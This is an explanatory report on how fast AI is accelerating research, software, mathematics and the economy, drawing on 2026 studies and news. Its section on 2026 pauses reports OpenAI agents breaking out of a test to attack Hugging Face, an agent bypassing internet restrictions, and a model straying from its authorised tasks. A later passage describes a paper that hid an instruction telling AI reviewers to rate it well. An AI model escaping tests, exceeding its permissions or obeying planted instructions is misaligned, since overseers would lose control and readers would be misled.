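The time per generation also has to shrink fast enough. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year and the third a third of a year, the first 10 generations take 2.9 years, the first 100 take 5.2 and the first 1,000 take 7.5. The total grows without limit, so only finitely many generations fit before any given date. If each generation instead takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into two years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that growth then reaches infinity even if each generation adds only a constant amount, or somewhat less each time, as long as the sum of the additions has no limit.

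Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time needed to produce each new generation can fall close to zero. A successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines would take decades to develop, and better pretraining takes months. An agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but such changes soon stop producing improvements unless the model changes too. Forethought answers that companies could use part of every gain in efficiency to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could finish in a third of the time and still train a model ten times as large. So far, companies have instead made their longest training runs longer each year. They might shorten them if models risked being out of date before training finished.

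This argument limits self-sustaining acceleration without ruling it out. Ord sketches a course in which progress starts at today's exponential rate, then accelerates as generations get shorter. Once generations can't get any shorter, progress continues at a new, much faster exponential rate, then levels off when AI reaches some limit of ability. The reproduction number (R) implies a similar limit on acceleration. If R is 1.5 and a generation takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold per generation, or 2.25-fold a year, however much research the company does in the meantime.

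A short record therefore cannot show that growth is heading for infinity. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, capability would still be finite at every date. In Ord's view, an elasticity above one is some evidence of an explosion, but how the elasticity changes and how short generations can get also matter. He suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times. He also warns that growth can be dangerous even if the shape of the curve doesn't change. For example, if AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take one year.

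### The pauses of 2026

People can still stop the process, and did so several times in 2026. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

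OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The pause covered all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with outside tools, according to the decision quoted in the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

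The pauses show that managers at both companies could halt training when they chose to, so the pace still depends on human decisions. But the pauses don't test whether acceleration can sustain itself. A laboratory would have to freeze its staff and chips while its AI kept working, and these pauses stopped the AI's work too. They were also too short to show up in any trend. At 14 ECI points a year, two weeks without progress would reduce the gain by about half a point.

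A longer pause would be harder to sustain, because a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

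## Whether research and software outside the AI laboratories have sped up

AI has made programs, papers and proofs much easier to write. People outside the AI laboratories are now producing more of all three, but it is less clear how many are useful or correct.

### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

Programmers took up AI early, and almost every stage of their work leaves a record. They save changes to their code in small bundles called *commits*. They open a *pull request* to ask colleagues to review a set of changes and merge it into the project's repository, where its code is stored. When the software is ready for users, the team publishes a *release*.

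Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week of the previous year, when fewer people had such tools. They studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types; interactive agents, which edit code alongside the programmer; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone. The table combines the effects of all three.

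| Measure of output | Output with AI tools, relative to output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The figure for lines of code exaggerates the change because agents write wordier code than people do. The figure for releases may be slightly too low. Demirer and colleagues counted autonomous agents' effect on releases as zero because the agents can't publish a release themselves, but their code may help a developer finish one sooner.

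To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the work arriving from the stage before with human effort. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, the model's formula is

y = (0.75 × x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here x is the amount of work arriving at a stage and y is the amount coming out, each as a multiple of its previous level, if human effort at that stage stays the same. The exponent of −3 follows from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the later stages. However large x gets, y can't exceed 1.59. The next table applies the formula repeatedly, first to the measured rise in lines of code from autocomplete and then to an unlimited supply of code.

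| Stage | Measured gain from autocomplete | Gain in the model | Gain in the model with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 228% (starting value) | unlimited |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Repositories | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% |

In the model, going from three times as much code to an infinite amount raises releases by less than half a percentage point. But this holds only if AI helps just with writing code. Interactive agents raised commits and pull requests far more than the model predicts from their effect on lines of code, probably because they also help with the later stages. The limit on releases therefore rises as AI takes over more of the process. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and its two main values come from a few measurements.

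Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and the Chrome Web Store but hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of apps have almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The figures also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which could be where AI helps most.

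GitHub's own totals have clearly accelerated. The number of pull requests merged each month rose roughly in a straight line from 2019 to 2024, then began to climb well above that line in early 2025. The number of new repositories did the same, though less steeply. A little over a year of faster growth is too short to show whether it is exponential, and these totals measure coding activity rather than its value.

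### When reviewers can't keep up

A company can push its programmers to use AI much more than the average developer on GitHub does. In June 2025 a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling merged pull requests per person within a year, and paid for unlimited use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

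By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after taking up AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimated a gain of about 1.46 times. That estimate is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Estimates of the average effect of taking up AI from other statistical methods ranged from 14% to 42%.

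The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance did, so the developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to reach the target. But He and colleagues had no measure of how useful the extra code was. Developers opened 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. Companies with a lot of old software may therefore gain much less.

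Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, so the AI cost of each pull request increased more than tenfold. That cost is still small compared with an engineer's salary, but the increase shows that the use of AI can grow exponentially without exponential growth in what people produce with it.

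Review became the limiting step. The company had more active developers and each produced more, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |
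| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. Slower damage wouldn't show up in that figure. For example, a later fault could take much longer to find if nobody at the company has read the code.

AI would remove the bottleneck if it could review code as reliably as people, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews with developers, found no support for the claim that AI review removes the difficulties caused by the larger volume of code. Developers mostly use AI to help them review, with 79% using it to understand a pull request or guide their reading and only 13% to 23% letting it produce review comments on its own. The interviews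 suggest that people turn to AI review because they already have too much to read, so a link between AI review and overload is not evidence that the first causes the second.

It is unclear how much more review AI-written code needs than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code. He et al. found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

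Some developers are skipping human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open repositories of AI software. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same share as in early 2024. For contributors who run fleets of agents, the share fell from about 50% before such agents existed to below 30%. Those contributors may be producing useful software quickly, but nobody else reviews most of it.

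### More papers with less behind the prose

Scientists also produce more after they start drafting with language models. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review). They found that scientists' output rose by 23.7% to 89.3% after this change, depending on their field and background.

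Preprints are submissions, so the increase doesn't show that scientists are discovering more. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but that language models had made it a sign of a weaker one.

This increases the number of submissions and also makes it harder to select the good ones. Suppose an editor receives 100 papers and has time to read 30 carefully. If writing quality is a rough guide to research quality, the editor can use it to choose, and most of the best papers will be among those 30. If submissions rise to 150 and the writing no longer helps, the editor in effect chooses 30 at random, and 80% of the good papers go unread. A rise in submissions could then mean that fewer good papers are published.

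AI use may also affect which questions scientists study. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers, counting every generation of AI from early machine learning to language models. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics was nearly 5% narrower, as researchers moved towards fields with plenty of data. The threefold difference doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research, because productive scientists with large budgets may be more likely to adopt AI. The narrowing is small, but it means that growth in the number of papers overstates how much new ground scientists are covering.

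Errors that any reviewer could catch are becoming more common in published work too. Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University checked nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to papers that don't exist, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The share of papers with such references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, which is still less than 0.4%. A false reference suggests that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked up the source, though it doesn't make the paper's result wrong.

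Using AI for peer review also creates problems. Retraction Watch describes a published paper containing a hidden instruction for any AI reviewer to give it a good review, written in tiny letters the same colour as a graph. The publisher has retracted the paper.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

Mathematics is a better test because a proof is either valid or not, and a computer can sometimes check it. The proof first has to be translated into a formal language such as Lean, which accepts it only if every step follows from the ones before. AI can now do much of this translation, so in mathematics it can speed up checking as well as discovery.

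AI has progressed very fast in research mathematics. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) credited AI with "significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics", citing the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946 and an OpenAI model solved in May 2026.

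Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that peer-reviewed journals have accepted proofs by AxiomProver, an AI system built by the start-up Axiom. The system has sometimes taken about 24 hours to produce a complete, machine-checked proof for an open problem.

In August OpenAI published ten results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. According to its paper, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding all the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's prices for an existing model, and each result came with a Lean proof. Lean checks whether a proof is correct, but not whether its ideas are new. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Human mathematicians had therefore done part of the work that OpenAI credited to Astra.

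On 6 October, OpenAI published a much larger set of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of results, so counting manuscripts roughly doubles the apparent number of discoveries. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group corresponds to one problem, about 9% of the problems led to a published result. The increase from ten results in August to 372 in October can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because OpenAI decides which problems to try and when to publish.

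About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics papers have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). An OpenAI representative similarly said that the company had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings.

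Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but a day is far too short to find most errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

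A Lean proof can also leave questions open. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and checking it took 17 more. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean proof probably solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the computer checked a different proof from the one mathematicians were reading.

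Credit for this result is also in dispute. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, say that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the mathematicians are right, the 88-hour figure excludes much of the human work behind the solution.

Three more claims followed on 26 October. OpenAI released proofs for two of them. It has withheld the third proof, which runs to 1,147 pages and concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, while five physicists consider what to do with it. Nobody can confirm the third claim until other experts can read the proof.

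Even a correct proof may be hard to use. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Others are more positive. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era, and Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

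A proof that nobody understands still settles whether a statement is true. But mathematicians also value proofs for introducing methods that other people can apply to new problems. If people can't extract such methods from an AI proof, it contributes less to later research than a human proof would. This loss would matter less if later AI systems could learn from the proofs directly.

### The test on 68 Erdős problems

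A company can choose to publish only its most impressive results, so an independent test needs a list of problems fixed in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provides one, drawn from a public catalogue of 652 open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the catalogue, selected 68 of the most difficult and interesting conjectures. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

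In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an AI system gets one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. To succeed, it must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and a separate program checks the proof. Nobody had solved any of the conjectures when Epoch AI set up the test in August, so a model with an earlier training cutoff couldn't have memorised an answer.

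Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, solved 2 of the 68 problems. With so few successes, the result is consistent with a success rate anywhere from almost zero to about 7%. Specialists had failed to solve these problems, and because Erdős died in 1996, people had had at least 30 years to work on most of them.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved. The count includes solutions from any source and at any cost, and many came from OpenAI's October release. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this difficulty before the test began. He and Epoch AI chose the list before the solutions appeared, so OpenAI couldn't have improved the result by leaving out its failures. This makes the 17 solutions the best evidence that AI has sped up discovery in mathematics.

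The gap between 2 and 17 has several possible causes. OpenAI's unreleased model may be better than Astra. OpenAI could also make repeated attempts and was not bound by Epoch AI's spending limit, though it says the average result in its release took the equivalent of only about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would let others calculate a success rate.

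The test also provides little evidence about how much mathematics still needs people to choose the questions, because Bloom picked these 68 from problems that mathematicians already considered important. Some questions in OpenAI's larger release were so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model, rather than anyone at the company, came up with them. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, AI has begun to take over choosing problems too, but people will still have to decide whether the answers matter.

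### Where experiments set the pace

Biologists and chemists have to check discoveries by growing cells, making compounds and waiting for results, rather than by running a program. AI can't shorten the time cells take to divide.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). But *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times, 2026) reports that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group's account is right, most of the time went into laboratory work by people, and the discovery was well advanced before Claude became involved. Claude's contribution could still have been important, depending on how much longer the group would have needed without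 it.

For medicines, the slow part is testing in patients. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, report a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In the trial, 71 patients took either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on the placebo. The trial mainly tested safety and had only 17 or 18 patients in each group, so larger and longer trials are needed to establish whether the drug works.

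Amdahl's law applies to drug development as it does to programming. Suppose finding a molecule takes four years and testing it takes seven. An AI that designed the molecule instantly would cut the total from 11 years to seven, so drugs would be developed about 1.6 times as fast. AI might help more by choosing better molecules. If one candidate in ten passes its trials today and AI raised that to one in five, testing the same number of candidates would produce twice as many medicines. Measuring that improvement will take years because many trials have to finish first.

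### Cheap checking and accepted results

Of these fields, mathematics has the clearest increase in accepted results, though it dates from 2026 and comes largely from one company. Software developers publish moderately more releases, but there is no sign yet that people use more new software. In scientific publishing, the evidence so far shows more submissions and weaker signals of quality. Experimental science has had individual successes, but too few to show a trend.

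The differences are consistent with how much time and effort checking takes. For Navier–Stokes, formalising and checking the proof took about a fifth as long as finding it, and software did the checking. A programmer can test quickly whether code runs, but finding out whether it is safe to maintain or worth using takes people and time. A scientific paper may need weeks of an expert's attention, and a drug needs years of trials. Where checking is slow, faster writing or design mainly increases the amount of work waiting to be checked.

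This could change quickly for code and for papers that rely on calculations, because better AI reviewers could check both without new laboratories. Physical experiments are harder to speed up. Automated laboratories could run more of them at once, but someone has to build and pay for those laboratories, and observing a patient's response to a year-long treatment will still take a year.

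## Whether plentiful AI labour speeds up technology and the economy

Reviewers, laboratories and clinical trials now hold back much of what AI produces, but the AI labour available for research is growing very fast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that this growth will outweigh these obstacles. They expect about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, beginning soon after AI systems can do as much research as people do.

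### The argument for a century in a decade

The argument has five premises:

1. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.
2. The cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast.
3. This growth will continue until AI's total research effort matches humanity's, and beyond.
4. AI effort can replace human effort in research, so total effort will then grow far faster than it does now.
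5. More research effort speeds up technology, even though ideas get harder to find and some experiments are slow.

Bloom and colleagues estimated that human research effort grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015. MacAskill and Moorhouse round this to 4%.

The figure for AI combines falling prices with growing computing power. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04, so the price of a given level of performance had fallen roughly tenfold a year. The computing power available for running models grew about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many copies of an equally capable model each year, an increase of 2,400%, or 600 times the 4% growth in human research.

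The ratio of 600 depends on measuring growth over a year. Over a month, the same trends amount to growth of 31% for AI and 0.33% for people, a ratio of 94. The tenfold fall in cost is uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a study of how best to train language models, which implies that ten times the effective training compute makes a model only about three times cheaper to run. The number of copies would then grow about eightfold a year.

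Even that would be far more than the argument needs. To work out the requirement, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = k × S^0.75 / A^2.4

S is total research effort, A is the level of technology and k is a constant. The exponent of 0.75 means that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 68%, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent of 2.4 means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Each doubling of A cuts the growth rate to about a fifth of its previous level unless research effort rises.

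If research effort grows 4% a year, technology eventually grows 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% / 2.4), which multiplies it by about 3.5 in a century. Achieving the same gain in ten years requires growth of about 13% a year. Research effort must first jump 21.5-fold to make progress ten times as fast. It must then grow 40% a year to maintain that pace as ideas get harder to find, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The total increase is about 620-fold, which means roughly doubling research effort every year.

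In the paper's conservative scenario, training runs stop getting larger and AI research effort grows only fivefold a year. According to the formula, that would still produce more than 300 years' worth of progress in a decade.

### How far the trends have to continue

The 4% figure leaves out the better computers and instruments that human researchers get every year. AI researchers could use most of the same tools, so the omission has little effect on the comparison.

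More seriously, the trends behind the 25-fold figure are linked. If algorithms stopped improving, investors would have less reason to pay for more chips, so both trends would slow. The conservative scenario allows for a slowdown, but it still assumes that each year the computing power for running AI doubles and algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold. The NanoGPT speedrun, which keeps model size and data fixed, suggests efficiency grows only about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, AI effort would grow 3.2-fold a year, which is still enough for the argument to hold. Without new chips, however, it would grow only 1.6-fold, slightly less than the argument requires. The argument therefore depends on continued investment in hardware unless AI also speeds up the search for better algorithms. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such feedback is about as likely as not to accelerate progress.

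MacAskill and Moorhouse's case that AI will match human researchers rests largely on benchmarks, such as multiple-choice science questions and short programming tasks. These tests give little evidence of whether AI can choose a research question or notice that an experiment has gone wrong, and agents still do poorly at open-ended research. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that benchmarks differ from real-world work. They expect parity within two decades and think it could come much sooner. They also extrapolated from a time horizon that doubled every seven months, and it has since grown faster.

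If AI's research effort comes to match that of people, it could do so abruptly. Suppose AI contributes 1% as much research effort as people do, and its contribution grows 25-fold a year. It would reach 25% of human effort after one year and more than six times human effort after two. The argument is therefore compatible with flat statistics today, but this also makes it hard to test in advance.

### Skills that AI can't practise in a data centre

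Anyone who measures AI labour by counting copies of a model assumes that those copies can do useful research in most fields. Reed doubts this in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He thinks AI gets good at tasks it can practise, and that companies lack the data it needs to practise most of them. The internet holds the code that programmers write, but for most other work it holds only descriptions and advice, and training a model on these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

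Reed thinks simulations would not solve the problem, because AI researchers sealed off in a data centre couldn't tell whether a simulated skill works outside it, and would improve their test scores instead. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. For example, he notes that the maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test. Some data don't exist yet, such as how customers will react to a product nobody has offered them.

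If Reed is right, AI labour will spread into each field only as fast as companies use AI there and collect the results. He calls part of this a guess. Mathematics is an exception, because a proof checker gives a model reliable feedback without contact with customers. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer a similar worry by pointing out that AI could reanalyse existing data, and that simulations can replace some experiments in materials science and biochemistry. That is plausible where the underlying physics is well understood, but less convincing for the effects of a new drug on patients or a new product on a market.

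### Why free labour may not be enough

Economists have a more general objection, which applies even if AI excels at everything it does. Most results need several inputs that can't replace one another, called *complements*.

If a project has two equally important tasks, each starting with an output of 1, and AI multiplies the output of only one, the effect on the project depends on how the tasks combine. Three kinds of average represent three possibilities. The arithmetic mean adds the two outputs and halves the sum. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root. The harmonic mean divides 2 by the sum of 1/x and 1/y, where x and y are the two outputs.

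| Output of the task that AI improves | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 |
| unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 2 |

With the harmonic mean, making half of the tasks free at most doubles the output. Amdahl's law has the same form.

MacAskill and Moorhouse account for experiments and equipment with a formula that behaves like a weighted geometric mean, with a weight of 70% on cognitive labour and 30% on physical inputs. Reaching ten times the current pace then takes 3.7 times as much cognitive labour as it would without physical constraints, and they allow for ten times as much to be safe. In this formula, enough extra cognitive labour can always make up for a shortage of physical inputs.

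A footnote in their paper shows how much depends on that. They try a formula in which multiplying research effort by a given factor always adds the same amount to the growth rate, as might happen if researchers ran out of work they could do in parallel. A ten-millionfold increase in effort then raises growth to 19.6% a year, just above the 15% needed for a tenfold acceleration in this version, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that with this formula "the case no longer seems clear".

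### Benjamin Jones's model of machines and people

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models research as a set of complementary tasks, which a laboratory with a fixed budget divides among people and machines. The machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. He mostly combines the tasks with a harmonic mean. An earlier study he co-wrote estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the median was close to what a harmonic mean implies. However, that study compared different teams of people, not people with machines.

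About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. Removing a third of the burden would make the same money go 1.5 times as far, and moving the money saved on machines to the remaining tasks would add another factor of 1.5. If AI could do only half of the machines' work, because laboratories still needed buildings and instruments, research would go only 1.44 times as fast.

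Taking over people's tasks matters much more. The next table shows this by applying Jones's formula to machines that are infinitely good at every task they do.

| Share of people's research tasks that machines take over | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25× |
| 25% | 4× |
| 50% | 9× |
| 80% | 56× |
| 90% | 225× |

In this model, a tenfold speed-up is impossible until machines take over slightly more than half of the tasks that people do now, however productive the machines are. Past that point, the more tasks machines take over, the less productive they need to be. They would have to become about 100 times as productive as today's research machines if they took over 60% of the tasks, but only about ten times as productive if they took over 80%.

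Jones offers everyday evidence that excelling at a single task achieves little. His computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix for a statistical analysis, a task that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced in proportion. Similarly, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, did an enormous amount of work that would otherwise have required experiments, but it has not sped up drug development as a whole very much.

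Jones's model doesn't refute MacAskill and Moorhouse, because they assume that AI will do nearly all the thinking in research. Suppose AI took over 70% of people's tasks and half of the machines' work, all for free, while instruments, buildings and the remaining staff stayed as they were. Research would then go about 7.4 times as fast, according to Jones's formula. That is close enough to tenfold that a modest change in the share of physical work would determine whether the speedup reached it. Jones expects that share to vary by field, with much larger gains in software design than in drug development.

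MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computing and simulation even if medicine made none. Jones answers that there is a second bottleneck, because the economy also combines complementary things and people need more than software. If half of the economy became ten times as productive and the other half didn't change, the harmonic mean in the first table would give an overall gain of 1.82-fold, compared with 5.5-fold for a simple average. People spend a smaller share of their income on whatever becomes cheap, so fast-improving industries shrink relative to the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this happened to farming.

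A smaller acceleration could still matter a great deal. Jones calculates that if productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards would increase about 50-fold in 150 years.

### How automating 13% of tasks could cause an explosion

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a very different result. They calculate what share of tasks AI would have to do to make economic growth explosive, or super-exponential. They find that if the share is the same throughout the economy, including in research, 13% is enough, and 8% would double the long-run growth rate.

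They model more feedback loops than studies of AI laboratories alone usually include. AI workers help design better algorithms and chips, which make AI workers more productive. AI workers also raise economic output, and companies spend part of the extra income on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues left measuring this economic feedback for later work.

Automating chip research has an especially strong effect because past research effort has greatly improved chips. As a simplified example, suppose AI does 13% of the work of chip research, and each 1% of extra research effort eventually makes chips 5% better, roughly Davidson's earlier estimate for AI chips. Adding 1% to the AI workforce then makes chips 0.65% better (0.13 × 5%), which is like adding another 0.65% to the AI workforce. That addition produces a further 0.42%, and so on, for a total of about 2.9% including the initial 1%, before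 counting better software or reinvested income. In the full model, automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production.

The low threshold depends on how the tasks combine. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson and colleagues explain that they used a geometric formula, which rules out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do. Under this formula, a 1% increase in AI labour adds 0.13% to the work of a sector in which AI does 13% of the tasks, however much AI labour there already is.

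When tasks are complementary, each further 1% of AI labour adds less to output, so the growth it causes trails off. In the two-task example with a harmonic mean, 1% more of the improving task adds 0.5% to output at first, 0.09% after that task has improved tenfold, and about 0.01% after it has improved a hundredfold. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti make this objection in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), which Davidson and colleagues discuss. They call the effect endogenous dampening, and the tasks that cause it are the *weak links* in the paper's subtitle.

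History gives some support to the idea of weak links. Machines in farming, manufacturing and calculation have taken over far more than 13% of the work people did a century ago, without causing explosive growth. That comparison isn't decisive, because older machines automated little of the thinking involved in research, including the design of better machines.

Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important, but argue that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, because each newly automated task removes a bottleneck. Their argument therefore depends on how quickly AI's range of tasks grows rather than on how much AI can do today. They also warn that just above the threshold, output could take many decades to explode. Their most dramatic simulation reaches infinite output within six years, but it assumes full automation of software research and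 5% automation everywhere else, and it leaves out bottlenecks.

### Robots and the remaining physical work

AI could remove more of the weak links if it also did physical work. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing economic models of full automation, conclude that machines that can copy themselves would raise growth dramatically even if people still did the research. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

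MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such automation to follow from faster research. They estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $100,000 today and could work five times as many hours as a person. If it fully replaced workers paid $50,000 a year, it would do $250,000 worth of work annually and pay for itself in less than six months. Reinvesting the income could then double the number of robots about twice a year.

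The estimate assumes that a robot can do the whole job, which is difficult to achieve. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of current general-purpose robots to an extremely drunk person's. They also expect a gradual start, because people would have to build and test the first capable robots. If their estimate is right, the economic acceleration would begin only after engineers solved robot control, some time after AI matched people at thinking.

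### What companies report so far

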